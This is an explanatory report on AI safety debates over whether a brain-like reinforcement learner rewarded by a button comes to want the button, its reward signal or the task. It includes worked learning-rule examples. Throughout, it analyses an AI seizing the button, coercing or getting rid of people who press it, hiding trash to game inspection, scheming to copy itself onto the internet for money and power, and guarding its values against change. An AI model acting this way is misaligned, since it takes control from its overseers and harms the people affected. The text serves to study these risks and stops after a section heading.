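# Whether a brain-like learner rewarded by a button comes to value the button itself

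## The learner, its reward and the button

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that train a machine with a numerical reward instead of worked examples. After the machine acts and receives a reward, a learning algorithm adjusts it to do more of whatever led to high reward. For example, a robot tidying a room picks up a crumpled paper bag and drops it into the trash can. A person watching presses a button on the wall, and a moment later a reward of 10 reaches the robot's learning algorithm. After enough repetitions, the robot tidies well.

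AI safety researchers disagree about what such a robot would want by then. It might want the trash in the can, the button pressed, the number itself, or some mixture. As long as the person holds the button and presses it honestly, all of these lead to the same tidy room. They lead to different behavior when the robot gets a chance to press the button itself or reach the wiring behind it.

The scene follows one in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) by Alex Turner, who wrote his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, discusses a similar button in *Reward button alignment* (2025), but his learner is a future AI that learns roughly as a human brain does. No such machine exists yet, so the dispute is about how its parts would work together.

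### The parts of a brain-like learner

Byrnes sets out the design in the series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022, most recently revised in 2026). (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do the full range of things people can do.) For this report, the learner has four parts, and it keeps learning for as long as it runs.

The *world-model* is the robot's learned picture of how things work. The robot starts with almost nothing and learns by predicting what it will observe next. For example, it learns that a bag it lets go of will fall, and that a person who walks toward the wall may press the button. The world-model consists of concepts, such as "bag", "can", "button" and perhaps, later on, "my own reward circuit". On Byrnes's account, a learner can only want things for which it has a concept, so a robot with no concept of a reward signal cannot want one, however many it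 has received.

The *value function* is a learned estimate of how good a thought, plan or situation is. It starts out useless and improves with experience. The *planner* proposes courses of action, uses the world-model to work out where they lead, and keeps the ones the value function scores highly. People seem to consider options one at a time. For example, someone thinks of going to the gym, then of going to the café, and keeps the thought that seems better.

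The last component is the *reward function*, the rule that determines the reward signal, which is the number the learning algorithm receives at each moment. In an AI, the designers write this rule, and it can be very short. Byrnes's *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) illustrates the rule's influence with AlphaZero, a game-playing program that gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the signs were swapped, the same program, trained on Reversi, would become superhuman at losing. In people and animals, the corresponding rule is a set of innate drives (pain is bad, eating when hungry is good), which Byrnes locates mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The chapter on the brain's "two subsystems" calls this mostly hardwired part of the brain the Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, makes up more than 90% of the brain and learns from scratch.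 The tidying robot's whole reward function is "10 if the button has just gone down, otherwise 0".

The value function scores a plan before the robot carries it out, and much of the argument depends on this. The reward function runs only on what has already happened. An earlier essay by Byrnes, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, makes this part of the definition of the learner, which cannot submit a hypothetical situation to the reward function. So a robot that considers taking the button for itself can judge that plan only by its value function, which past experience has shaped. *Reward button alignment* describes a two-step loop. The learner picks a plan using its current world-model and value function. After it has acted, the value function shifts toward what the reward function delivered.

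On Byrnes's account, the learner can therefore know that an action would produce reward without being motivated to take it. Its world-model might correctly predict that shorting a certain wire would produce an enormous reward, but if the value function gives the thought of shorting the wire a middling score, the robot goes on picking up bags. One of the main points in dispute is whether a capable learner would remain unmotivated by a reward it can predict.

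The current text of Byrnes's series develops a point that the older essay only sketched, that the brain's hardwired circuitry also responds to thoughts as they occur. This circuitry receives the learned guess about how good a thought is and can either accept or override it. For example, a badly nauseous person finds even the plan of eating cake unpleasant, without any new experience of cake to learn from. Reward in a brain therefore depends partly on what the animal is thinking, whereas in textbook reinforcement learning it usually depends only on situations and actions. This complication matters little for a bare button, because the reward depends only on whether the button has gone down.

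Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain does reinforcement learning at all. Byrnes acknowledges this in the discussion under *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, and attributes much of the disagreement to how broadly people define the term. The 2026 revision uses a deliberately minimal definition, in which anything that combines reinforcement learning with a model counts as *model-based* reinforcement learning. For example, a child who touches a hot stove learns by reinforcement to avoid touching it again, and uses a model, an understanding of kitchens, to avoid it. According to an *Asterisk* essay, engineers use this approach today for game playing and robotics, but train large language models differently.

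The main alternative is *model-free* learning, and the kind that matters here is policy-gradient training. A single network, the policy, takes in what the robot observes and puts out a probability for each action. After each attempt the algorithm changes the network's weights θ by an amount proportional to

(R − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

where R is the reward that followed, b is a baseline such as the usual reward, π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to action a in situation s, and ∇ is the direction in weight-space that raises that probability fastest. If the reward beat the baseline, the action becomes more likely; if it fell short, less likely. Some versions also learn a value estimate, but they use it to grade past actions and have no need to compare future plans with it. Nothing in the recipe requires a separate planner. A large network may come to plan internally, or it may not,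 and from the outside it can be hard to tell. In the model-based learner the engineers build the planning in.

Turner and Byrnes are therefore partly writing about different kinds of learner. In September 2023 Turner added a note to *Reward is not the optimization target* saying that it applies only to model-free policy-gradient methods, although he suggests in the body of the essay that its main lessons carry over to model-based ones.

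### One update, worked through

The usual way to train a value function is temporal-difference learning. It compares two successive moments and computes a prediction error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that arrives between the two moments, and V(now) and V(next) are the value function's estimates for the earlier and later moments. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The error δ (delta) is positive when things turn out better than estimated and negative when they turn out worse. The algorithm then adds αδ to V(now), where α (alpha) is the learning rate, which moves V(now) a small part of the way toward the better estimate, r + γV(next).

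Suppose "now" is the moment when the person's finger touches the button, and the value function puts it at 4. "Next" is the moment just after the press, with more trash still lying about and more presses to come, and the value function puts that at 5. The reward is 10 and γ is 0.9. Then

δ = 10 + 0.9 × 5 − 4 = 10.5

With α at 0.1, the estimate for "finger on the button" rises from 4 to 5.05.

The effect then spreads backward in time, which is how a learner comes to care about things that happen well before any reward. The moment just before, when the bag lands in the can, might start with a value of 1. No reward arrives between that moment and the finger touching the button, so r is 0. But the value of the finger touching the button has just risen to 5.05, so on the next round δ = 0 + 0.9 × 5.05 − 1, or about 3.5, and "bag lands in the can" gains value too.

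If V(next) stays at 5, the value of "finger on the button" climbs until it reaches 14.5. At that point δ is zero and learning stops, even though the robot still receives 10 for every press. Surprise drives learning, and a fully expected reward produces none. Recordings from animals partly fit this account. The Asterisk essay notes that the responses of some dopamine neurons closely parallel prediction errors like δ.

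Now suppose somebody secretly disconnects the button. The person presses it, no reward arrives, and δ = 0 + 4.5 − 14.5 = −10. The value of "finger on the button" drops to 13.5, and further unrewarded presses lower it more. So any claim about what this robot wants must specify a time, because the robot may want the button pressed today and want it much less after a week of presses without reward.

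The formula determines how much value changes but not which concept's value changes, and a brain-like learner has many concepts active at once. When the 10 arrives, the robot may have in mind the bag, the can, the person's hand, the button and the click. *Credit assignment* is the process that decides which of these gain value. Byrnes's first approximation is that whatever the learner is thinking about at that moment gets the credit. Most of the disagreement about the button is over what the learner would be thinking about.

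### From the trash can to the update

A chain of causes connects the tidy floor to the change in the robot's value function. The robot puts the trash in the can, the person judges that it has done the job, the person presses the button, current flows in a wire behind the wall, the reward signal goes to 10, and the algorithm updates the value function. Someone who says the robot "wants reward" could mean any of several of these steps. In ordinary English, a reward is something given for good work, which puts it near the middle of the chain, but in the mathematics it is the number in the reward signal, near the end.

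One reader, commenting on Turner's later essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), suggests drawing out the chain and asking which point on it the AI's planning aims at. For the tidying robot, the answers would be as follows.

| What the robot values | What it would do, given the chance |
|---|---|
| Trash in the can | Tidy an empty house with the button disconnected |
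| The person's favorable judgment | Push the trash under the sofa, if the person never looks there |
| The button going down | Press the button itself, and guard it against anyone who might remove it |
| Current in the wire | Open the wall and short the wire |
| A high reward signal | Overwrite the number in its own memory |

Wanting the update itself would be strange, since it would mean wanting one's future self altered. Turner relies on this strangeness in the 2022 essay by renaming reward the "cognition-updater" and asking why a robot would want more of it.

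Wanting the button pressed is easy to confuse with wanting the signal, because in normal operation each press brings the signal. If the robot with a screwdriver, in front of the wall, wants a high signal, shorting the wire works better than using the button. A robot that wants the button pressed gains nothing by shorting the wire, and may even see it as harmful, since it could foresee that its attachment to the button would fade afterward. Both robots have a reason to take the button away from the person, so seizing it shows little more than that the robot cares about something beyond trash. To learn more, an experimenter would have to separate the press from the signal and observe the robot's first choice, before new experience had time to change its values.

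The chain also helps distinguish two terms that writers often confuse. *Specification gaming* means earning reward through an unintended solution to the task, whatever the motive. Hiding trash under the sofa is an example, and so is a robot pressing its own button, since reward under the rule depends only on whether the button has gone down. *Wireheading* means obtaining the signal by acting directly on the mechanism that produces it, as the robot does when it shorts the wire or edits its memory. Turner argues in the 2025 essay that the phrase "reward hacking" covers both, so evidence of gaming is too easily mistaken for evidence that an AI wants the signal.

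Specification gaming and wireheading can be hard to tell apart. Another commenter there brings up an AI that was told to make a program run fast and overwrote the timer so that it reported zero. The reply treats the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, so the trick is specification gaming. Someone who counted the timer as part of the reward function would call it wireheading. The parts are easier to distinguish when the reward comes from a button on a wall.

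### Wireheading drives and reward optimizers

The word "wireheading" comes from experiments in which a wire delivers current to an animal's brain; in 1954 researchers reported that rats would press a lever to get the current. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes distinguishes two strengths of this drive. A learner with a *weak wireheading drive* wants more reward, other things being equal, while one with a *strong wireheading drive* wants more reward and cares about nothing else. A robot with a weak drive might short the wire when it had little else to do, but refuse if that meant leaving the room in a mess.

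Turner's 2022 essay defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that gets plenty of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. In the essay's example, a reward optimizer would choose reward without eating pizza over eating pizza without reward. Turner's test concerns choices, so an agent could pass it without explicitly representing reward. Byrnes's claims about drives concern the learner's internal workings, where a desire is an actual part of the mechanism.

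The two vocabularies don't match exactly. A robot might want the button pressed but have no interest in the signal. Given a choice between a press with no tidying and tidying with no press, it takes the press. It therefore counts as a reward optimizer as long as the wire is intact, even though it has no wireheading drive. Turner's test distinguishes wanting the task done from wanting anything later in the chain, but it can't distinguish wanting the button pressed from wanting the signal unless someone cuts the wire.

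Textbooks add to the confusion by describing reinforcement learning as reward maximization. In lecture slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx summarizes the standard formalism as saying that reward both teaches the agent and is its target. These two roles may coincide for an idealized agent that has finished learning, but people disagree about whether they coincide for a robot that is still learning and whose value function has been shaped by a few hundred button presses.

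In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes argues that a brain-like learner that has seen the button pressed and felt the result will come to want the button pressed, provided its designers set things up suitably. Turner argues that reward shapes the learner's habits of thought without becoming its main aim, so the robot would mostly care about things like putting trash away. Others hold that a learner capable enough to understand its own training would end up wanting the reward itself, and would treat putting trash away and getting the button pressed as means to it.

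## The view that a visible button becomes a goal

Byrnes compares the reward button to an addictive drug. People who have tried such a drug a few times tend to want it again, and he expects a brain-like learner to want the button pressed for much the same reason. *Reward button alignment* explains this through credit assignment. Each time the robot sees a hand push the button, the reward arrives a moment later, and nothing else the robot can see predicts the reward as well. So when the value function changes, the concept "the button goes down" gains most of the value, and the planner starts to favor plans that end with the button being pressed.

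A developer could then get the AI to work by promising to press the button. In Byrnes's example, the AI gets $100,000 of seed money and a promise that the owner will press the button after withdrawing $1 billion from the same account and spending a year checking for lawbreaking. The AI doesn't have to care about the money or the owner for this to work. Byrnes still calls it a terrible plan, because a capable enough AI would seize the button and get rid of anyone who might interfere with it. He analyzes the plan partly because he expects people to try it.

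Byrnes is confident only about what the AI would want, which he considers unusually easy to predict in this case. It is usually hard to predict which goals a learner will pick up from its reward, especially if the designers hope for something abstract, like a desire to be helpful. Unlike helpfulness, a button press is a single event that a camera can show. Byrnes also assumes security good enough that the AI has no workable way to take the button or manipulate the person.

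Byrnes predicts that the AI will want the button to be pressed, not that it will want the reward signal. In reply to a commenter on *Reward button alignment*, he compares the AI to a hungry person, who wants food even though eating also leads to reward in the brain. He wonders whether he caused confusion by calling it a "reward button" instead of a "big red button". He thinks the AI probably wouldn't also want reward for its own sake, but he doesn't rule it out.

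### What has to be in place

Byrnes used to sound less sure. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* he wrote that a robot controlled by a remote with a reward button might or might not want to grab the remote. The later essay describes how to set things up so that the AI does want the button pressed:

- The AI has to experience a few presses and the rewards that follow. Telling it about the button isn't enough, just as nobody gets addicted to a drug by hearing that it exists.
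- It has to see the press, for example on a video feed.
- Other sources of reward, such as a curiosity drive, have to be clearly weaker than the button. To be safe, the designers could turn them off and reset the value function to zero before the first press.
- It should already understand the world fairly well, perhaps from a closed training environment that includes YouTube videos.
- The person should have a record of pressing the button when they said they would.

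Resetting the value function would leave the world-model intact. The robot would still know what bags and cans are, but no plan involving them would appeal to it. Byrnes believes the reset need not make the AI less capable. One of his replies to critics depends on this assumption about a machine nobody has built.

While the presses affect what the robot wants, the record of kept promises affects whether it believes that tidying will bring a press. A robot that doubts this might not tidy, however badly it wants one. Byrnes quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who discussed schemes like this in *Superintelligence* (2014) and listed reasons for an AI to doubt its operator. The operator might change their mind, raise the standard, fail to notice the finished job, or fall ill. If those risks together exceed the risk of trying to seize the reward mechanism, the AI does better by trying to seize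 it.

### Why a few presses should be enough

Byrnes argues that reinforcement learning does not always take millions of rewards, so an AI might not need millions of button presses to learn to pursue them. AlphaZero needed millions of rewards to get good at Go, but Byrnes considers this a limitation of AlphaZero. Someone who has eaten one delicious meal at a restaurant can plan a return visit, including booking a table and working out which bus to take while the road is closed. They already know about telephones and buses, so the meal only had to teach them that the restaurant is good.

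The robot is in the same position if it understands the world before the first press. Its value function only has to learn that the button going down is good, and the planner can work out how to make that happen. A commenter asked how this fits with animal training, where a trainer may have to reward closer and closer approximations to a trick. Byrnes answered that trainers do this because dogs don't understand English, whereas a person can tell an AI what will earn a press.

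The arithmetic shows how much "a few" depends on the learning rate. Suppose the button's value starts at 0, each press brings a reward of 10, and nothing that happens after the press matters. The prediction error is then 10 minus the button's current value. With a learning rate of 0.5, half of the error is added each time:

- first press: 0 + 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5
- second press: 5 + 0.5 × (10 − 5) = 7.5
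- third press: 7.5 + 0.5 × (10 − 7.5) = 8.75

By the seventh press the value is above 9.9. With a learning rate of 0.1, three presses would only bring it to about 2.7, and it would take 22 to pass 9. But the button only needs to be worth more than the alternatives to direct the robot's behavior, so 2.7 is enough if the designers have reset everything else to zero. Byrnes's claim about a few presses is therefore most secure when his condition about competing drives holds.

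### Which concept gets the credit

So far the button has been the only concept available. A real learner would also have in mind the hand, the click, and possibly its own reward circuit. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* suggests that timing, a "finders keepers" rule, and priors influence which of these concepts gain value.

Credit goes mainly to whatever the learner has in mind just before the prediction error. The button press is well timed to receive credit because it comes slightly before the reward. The reward signal arrives with the error, and any feeling it produces comes later still, so both are too late to receive much credit.

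However, the result depends on exactly when the brain assigns credit. Byrnes imagines someone walking down the street, thinking about last night's television, when a stranger punches them in the back. If the brain assigned credit instantly, they would come to dread the television show. Byrnes thinks the brain mostly avoids this by turning attention to the pain first and assigning credit afterward. That leaves a short gap in which a robot's thoughts could turn from the button to the reward itself. Timing still favors the button, but Byrnes accepts that the reward signal may sometimes be on a learner's mind when credit is assigned, and so gain some value.

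The first concept that predicts the reward well tends to keep the credit ("finders keepers"), because it removes the prediction error that any later concept would need to gain credit. Byrnes relates this to blocking, an effect known from animal experiments. In his example, a child learns that eating candy is good. Years later, the same person learns that certain brain signals accompany eating candy and predict the reward just as well, but they don't start craving the signals.

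The same thing can happen to the robot. Suppose the button's value has reached 10, and the robot then studies a wiring diagram and acquires a new concept, "the circuit behind the button". At the next press, the robot has both concepts in mind. If the value function adds their values, it predicts a reward of 10 + 0 = 10. The actual reward is 10, so the error is zero and the circuit concept gains no value. This stays true for every later press, even though the robot knows that the circuit delivers the reward.

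Suppose instead that the robot knows about the circuit from the start and both concepts are equally salient. Each press still corrects half of the error in the value function, but the correction is split equally between the two concepts. Each concept is worth 2.5 after the first press, 3.75 after the second and 4.375 after the third, and both approach 5.

| When the robot learns about the circuit | Final value of the button | Final value of the circuit |
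|---|---|---|
| After the button has reached 10 | 10 | 0 |
| After three presses | 9.375 | 0.625 |
| Before the first press | 5 | 5 |

This is in some tension with Byrnes's condition that the AI understand the world before anyone presses the button, because such an AI may well know about reward circuits, including its own. If it does, finders keepers offers little protection. But Byrnes doesn't rely on the robot's ignorance. In one exchange he imagines a robot that understands the button perfectly well and keeps a drawer full of similar ones for its projects. For such a robot, his case has to rest on the press being much more salient than the circuit at the moment of reward. If it were four times as salient, the button would end up at 8 and the circuit at 2, and the circuit's share would be something like a weak wireheading drive.

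*Priors.* A learner may also have a built-in bias about what kind of concept gets credit. Byrnes suspects a bias toward things that are simple functions of the senses. The robot sees a hand on a button, but it has to infer that it has a reward circuit. Animals show similar biases. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that came before a shock and to feel sick at a taste that came before vomiting, but they don't easily learn to freeze at a taste or feel sick at a sound. This is possibly because the part of the brain that predicts nausea receives information about tastes but not sounds. Byrnes said he was still confused about how such priors work. In an AI they would presumably depend on how the engineers connected the parts, so they are the least certain support for his prediction.

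Finders keepers also protects the button's value only while the button reliably predicts the reward. Suppose a loose wire makes some presses fail, and a small lamp shows the robot whether the circuit is live. When the circuit is dead, the robot expects 10 and gets 0, so the button's value falls from 10 to 5. On the next press the lamp is on, and the robot expects 5 and gets 10. Half of that error, 2.5, is split equally between the button and the live circuit, so the button rises to 6.25 and the circuit to 1.25. If the robot keeps experiencing both live and dead presses, the button's value ends up near 0 and the circuit's near 10. Byrnes's argument therefore depends on the button being reliable as well as visible.

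### The cookie machine

Byrnes wrote a dialogue on the question between an optimist and a pessimist. The pessimist begins with a machine that dispenses a cookie whenever something arbitrary happens, such as a wispy cloud passing overhead. The machine's owner wants the cookies, not the clouds, and if they could open the machine and take the cookies without bad consequences, they would do so and forget about the clouds. In the same way, the pessimist argues, an AI rewarded for being helpful would grab the reward button as soon as it could.

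The optimist points out that the story depends on the cookie. The owner sees and holds it just before the reward, so the cookie gets most of the credit and the cloud gets little. To show this, the optimist imagines a case without the cookie, in which someone secretly puts a device in your brain's reward system, watches you through a one-way mirror, and presses a remote control whenever you look at a wispy cloud. You would come to like looking at wispy clouds. If the experimenter then explained the trick, you wouldn't immediately stop liking it. The optimist is less sure whether you would eventually stop.

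The pessimist accepts this, and both sides agree that an AI that can see someone pressing a reward button will want to grab the button, or perhaps force the person to press it. So the cookie machine is a good argument against letting the AI see the press. It doesn't show that learners in general want their reward signal, since the owner wants cookies and doesn't particularly care what happens in the brain's reward system.

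Both stories are thought experiments whose results readers have to imagine. They are weak evidence about a machine whose only reward is a button, because readers imagine the results with human brains, which have many other drives. The cookie story also leaves out how value spreads backward in temporal-difference learning. If a cloud reliably comes before a cookie, the sight of a cloud should gain some value of its own, and the owner might well cheer up on seeing one.

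### Hiding the button

If a visible press gets the credit for the reward, the designers could hide the press. *Reward button alignment* describes a version in which the AI sends emails. After it presses "send", the people in charge sometimes pause it, read and score the email, and restart it with the reward arriving immediately. The AI doesn't experience the pause, so it never sees a hand moving toward a button or a disapproving face, and the reward seems to come directly from sending the email. Byrnes says that sending a good email would feel satisfying to the AI, the way swallowing food does to a hungry person.

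The tidying robot could work the same way. The person freezes it when a bag lands in the can, inspects the room, and restarts it with a reward of 10. Over three rewards, the value of "bag lands in the can" rises to 5, 7.5 and then 8.75. The button gains no value because the robot has never seen it.

Byrnes still thinks this would go wrong, for a reason he gives in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025). He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on what is visible from outside, such as the AI's actions or the state of the world. A person inspecting the room will sometimes miss things, such as trash the robot has pushed under the sofa, and the robot will get the reward anyway. "The room looks tidy" then predicts the reward better than "the room is tidy", so value shifts toward it, much as it shifted from the button to the circuit when the wire was loose.

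Byrnes argues that punishing the robot whenever someone finds the trash wouldn't fix this. The robot would have one concept for breaking a rule unnoticed, which feels good, and another for breaking a rule when somebody notices, which feels bad. Each punishment would teach it more about which actions people notice. He compares the robot to a prisoner whom guards have punished for several escape attempts. If a riot later leaves the gates open and a bus is waiting outside, the prisoner won't stay in the cell out of a learned dislike of escaping. Byrnes also doesn't expect the AI to settle on "follow the rules" just because that is simpler than a rule with an exception. He points to MuZero, a game-playing program whose value function can learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue.

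He expects that the resulting AI would secretly send a copy of itself onto the internet to gather money and power if it thought it could get away with it. He admits that the basic argument isn't conclusive, because reinforcement learning often fails to find the strategy that would earn the most reward. He also leaves open what the AI would be trying to achieve. For example, it might want to write a good scientific paper, but he thinks it would more likely want to impress the people grading the paper. On this account, hiding the button stops the press from becoming a goal, but the AI comes to want something close to passing inspection instead.

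One commenter asked what would happen if the AI later discovered the hidden button. It might protect the values it had already learned, or it might switch to the button because it yields more reward. Byrnes thinks a fully capable brain-like AI would almost certainly have a model of its own values and prefer to keep them, even if that meant somewhat less reward. He presents this as his expectation and doesn't derive it from the learning rule.

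### Addicts, other buttons and leftover value

Several readers of *Reward button alignment* accepted that the AI would come to place some value on the button but doubted that it would end up simply wanting the button pressed. One of them extended Byrnes's comparison with drugs. Human addicts often wish they didn't want the drug, and a clever AI might likewise see its attachment to the button as foreign to its other goals and try to remove it.

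Byrnes replies that addicts want to quit because they want other things too, such as health or the respect of their families, but his setup removes the other drives before the first press. He compares the result to clinical depression, in which music, friends and everything else a person used to enjoy lose their appeal. If only the button appeals to the AI, the AI has no motive to give it up. This answers the objection if the designers remove the other drives. If they keep a curiosity drive because it makes the AI more capable, the AI has at least one other thing to want, and we can only guess whether it would ever turn against the button. Another commenter noted that the comparison with addicts looks too reassuring, because addiction tends to weaken people, which limits the harm they can do, while an AI could become more capable as it collects reward.

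The reader who raised the objection suggested that the AI's attachment might generalize in odd ways, for example to the mental state that accompanies a press, or to a mixture of all the ideas it had in mind when presses happened. Byrnes considers a simpler case, in which the AI starts wanting other red buttons pressed. When it gets someone to press one, no reward comes and it is disappointed. If the second button started with a value of 6 because it looked like the first, two presses without reward would bring it down to 1.5. Byrnes makes the same point about an AI that watches a video of the real button being pressed. No reward follows, so the AI learns that the video isn't the real thing.

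This reply relies on continuous learning. Byrnes says his critic is thinking of a system trained once and then deployed with fixed values, whereas a brain-like learner keeps updating. Each time it acts on a mistaken idea of what is good, the result corrects the idea, and he doesn't think the correction would take many repetitions.

However, continuous learning can correct only what the AI tries, and only if the result is disappointing. If the AI builds a second button and wires it to its own reward channel, pressing that button brings reward, so learning strengthens the new desire. Byrnes agrees that this could happen and would rely on computer security to prevent it, for as long as that security lasts. Learning also doesn't correct how the AI gets the button pressed, because the reward is 10 whether the person presses willingly, presses under threat, or has been replaced by a robot arm.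 Byrnes lists several possibilities of this kind for what such an AI would do if it gained power, and says he can't tell which it would choose. He adds that learning may come too late if an action is irreversible, such as the AI rewriting its own code, or not at all if the AI deliberately avoids the action, as people avoid addictive drugs.

A few months later, in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes argued that continued learning tends to fit an AI's motives to the reward function too well, so that the AI exploits the function's errors and edge cases, for instance by forcing people to give positive feedback. The learning that teaches the robot to ignore the wrong buttons could therefore also teach it that a forced press is as good as a voluntary one.

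The steps that lead up to a press gain value too. Another commenter gave the examples of the person walking toward the button and the general usefulness of gaining knowledge, and asked whether the AI, when it becomes able to reflect on what it wants, will endorse only the presses or also care about these earlier steps for their own sake.

Byrnes's account of human habits gives this worry some support. When he first got a smartphone, he took it out to check Twitter. After a while he found himself taking it out without knowing why, because reaching for the phone had gained value of its own. He thinks brains don't draw a deep distinction between things people want as a means and things they want as an end. Yet in the comments he describes the button plan as one in which the AI does its task purely as a means, like someone who climbs the stairs to fetch a sweater without particularly liking stairs.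 With enough repetition, the robot might come to value tidying for its own sake, as Byrnes came to value reaching for his phone.

Continuous learning would remove some of this leftover value. With a discount factor of 0.9, "bag lands in the can" would settle at about 9 if a press worth 10 always followed. If the presses stopped and the robot kept tidying, three unrewarded bags would reduce the value to about 1.1. But a robot that had taken control of the button might stop tidying. It would then never learn that tidying no longer brought a press, and the value would stay at 9. It is unclear whether that value would affect a robot that could press its own button all day.

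If a lot of value stayed on the earlier steps, the robot would care about trash in the can for its own sake, which is close to what Turner expects. Byrnes sees no contradiction between his argument and Turner's. He takes Turner to deny, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, that every AI trained this way must come to want its button pressed. Byrnes claims only that designers can get an AI that wants this by following his instructions, and he suggests hiding the button to get one that doesn't care about the press.

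## The view that reward shapes the learner and is not its aim

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner compares reward to a chisel that cuts grooves into the agent's thinking. He thinks it is a mistake to picture reward as the robot's goal. When the person presses the button and the robot receives the reward of 10, the robot changes a little. Whether it comes to care about the reward depends on what that change strengthens.

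His main example is a person who goes out for pizza with friends after work. The first bite triggers reward in the brain, and credit assignment picks out the thoughts and decisions that led to it. Perhaps the person had thought that it would be fun to see their friends, that the pizza shop was nearby, that it was time to take out their wallet, and that they should bite the slice near their mouth. All of these thoughts become more likely in similar situations. Reward can also create new thoughts, such as that it's a bad idea to buy pizza when mostly full. But the person wasn't thinking about reward, so the bite doesn't make them care more about it.

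Another diner might sit down thinking that pizza is sure to activate their reward circuitry. Credit assignment would then correctly reinforce that thought, and after enough meals the diner would do more and more things for the sake of reward. Turner accepts this as one path to wireheading. But the diner also had to think about where the shop was and how to get in, and those thoughts would be reinforced too. Turner concludes that the most direct way to become a reward optimizer is to already be making decisions with reward in mind.

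The tidying robot is mostly thinking about trash when the button is pressed, so each press strengthens rules of thumb such as "if there is trash in the middle of the picture, grab it". Suppose the robot then works out what the button does, and predicts that pressing it would make the robot press it more in future. Turner asks why the robot would want that. Nothing in its history has strengthened thoughts about being reinforced, so the prediction has no particular appeal to it.

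The robot might still take the button to stop anyone from changing its values. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarks in a footnote to *Reward is not the optimization target* that the AI would probably want control of the button for this reason. A robot that cares only about trash could therefore never press the button but still guard it as fiercely as a robot addicted to it would.

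### What an update strengthens

Turner originally wrote that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he corrected the essay because this isn't always true of policy-gradient training. The current version describes reward as making certain actions more likely in certain situations.

A very small network shows why the correction matters. Suppose the network decides whether to grab by adding up the weights of the active concepts. "Trash in view" has a weight of 2. "This grab will bring reward" has a weight of 0, so it has no influence on the decision. Both concepts are equally active when the robot grabs a bag, and a better reward than usual follows. The policy-gradient formula then raises both weights by the same amount, say 0.1. The thought about reward will now contribute a little to the next grab, even though it did nothing to cause this one.

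So reward can start to matter to the robot as long as it expects reward while it acts, even if it isn't yet acting for the sake of reward. If it has no concept of reward, there is no weight to raise, and Turner's argument holds. Turner also keeps a weaker version of his original claim, that training most easily changes a network along the lines of concepts it already uses. For example, someone who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear might learn to run from large furry animals.

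Turner anticipates the question of why a robot wouldn't think, early in training, "if putting trash away will lead to reward, then grab it". He answers by supposing that the room is blue and asking why the robot wouldn't think "if putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue, then grab it", and become preoccupied with blue walls. Nobody worries about that, and Turner asks why anyone would start with the hypothesis about reward.

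It is fair to ask for a reason, and there is one, at least for a robot that can predict its reward. Suppose it makes ten grabs, five at bags and five at bare floor. Each grab at a bag turns out better than usual and raises the weight of every active concept by 0.1. Each grab at the floor turns out worse than usual and lowers the weight of every active concept by 0.1.

| Concept | When it is active | Change after ten grabs |
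|---|---|---|
| The wall is blue | All ten grabs | 0 |
| There is trash in view | The five grabs at bags | +0.5 |
| This grab will bring reward | The five grabs at bags, if the robot predicts accurately | +0.5 |

Training does not strengthen thoughts about the wall, because the wall is there whether or not the grab succeeds. It strengthens an accurate expectation of reward as much as the thought "trash in view". It may strengthen that expectation more if the robot has several jobs, because every job strengthens it, while only tidying strengthens thoughts about trash. Turner concedes this possibility for an agent that solves mazes and also writes sonnets, but he adds that such training selects just as strongly for agents that do the mazes and the sonnets.

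### Whether training selects for reward-seekers

That last remark is part of his answer to a different objection, which is that training keeps the changes that raise the score, so it seems that it should produce agents that try to score highly. Turner agrees that training selects for high reward but argues that selecting for something doesn't guarantee agents that want it. Evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly success at passing on one's genes, including through relatives, but hardly anyone has maximizing it as a goal. He adds that even if reinforcement learning did turn out to produce reward optimizers, the selection argument alone would have been too weak to show it.

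He also replies that selection is never for reward alone. Suppose an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, which is the only red object around. Every agent that earns reward has also reached the goal and a red object, so selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. An agent that wants reward therefore has no advantage over one that wants to reach the goal or red things.

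The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in the discussion under *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to work better than trying to complete the task. Gradient descent, the method that adjusts the network, would therefore favor reward-seeking over time. He thought the system would instead learn to want the task only if reward matched it perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition.

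Suppose the person with the button misjudges one tidy room in twenty and doesn't press. A robot that aims only to tidy gets 95 presses in 100 attempts, for an average reward of 9.5. A robot that aims at the press learns what this person overlooks and what they like to see, and gets all 100, for an average of 10. Selection can therefore favor the second robot. If the person judged perfectly, both robots would average 10 and Turner's reply would hold.

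In that discussion, Lukas Finnveden made much the same point about AIs trained on human ratings, which could almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like. Byrnes answered that training favors a policy with slightly higher reward only if other things are equal. For example, many training methods include regularization, a pressure toward simpler or smaller networks, which could favor a policy that gets a little less reward. Turner doubted that gradient descent would reliably reach the policy with the highest reward. He expects an agent in the early or middle stages of training to be a collection of rules of thumb that switch on in particular contexts.

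Christiano's argument identifies a real pressure toward reward-seeking whenever the reward is slightly wrong, as it nearly always is. Nobody in the exchange worked out how strong that pressure is. A gap of half a point in ten might be decisive over a million attempts, or it might never matter because training never produces a robot that aims at the button press.

### Three claims under one title

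The title of Turner's essay covers three claims, which need different kinds of support.

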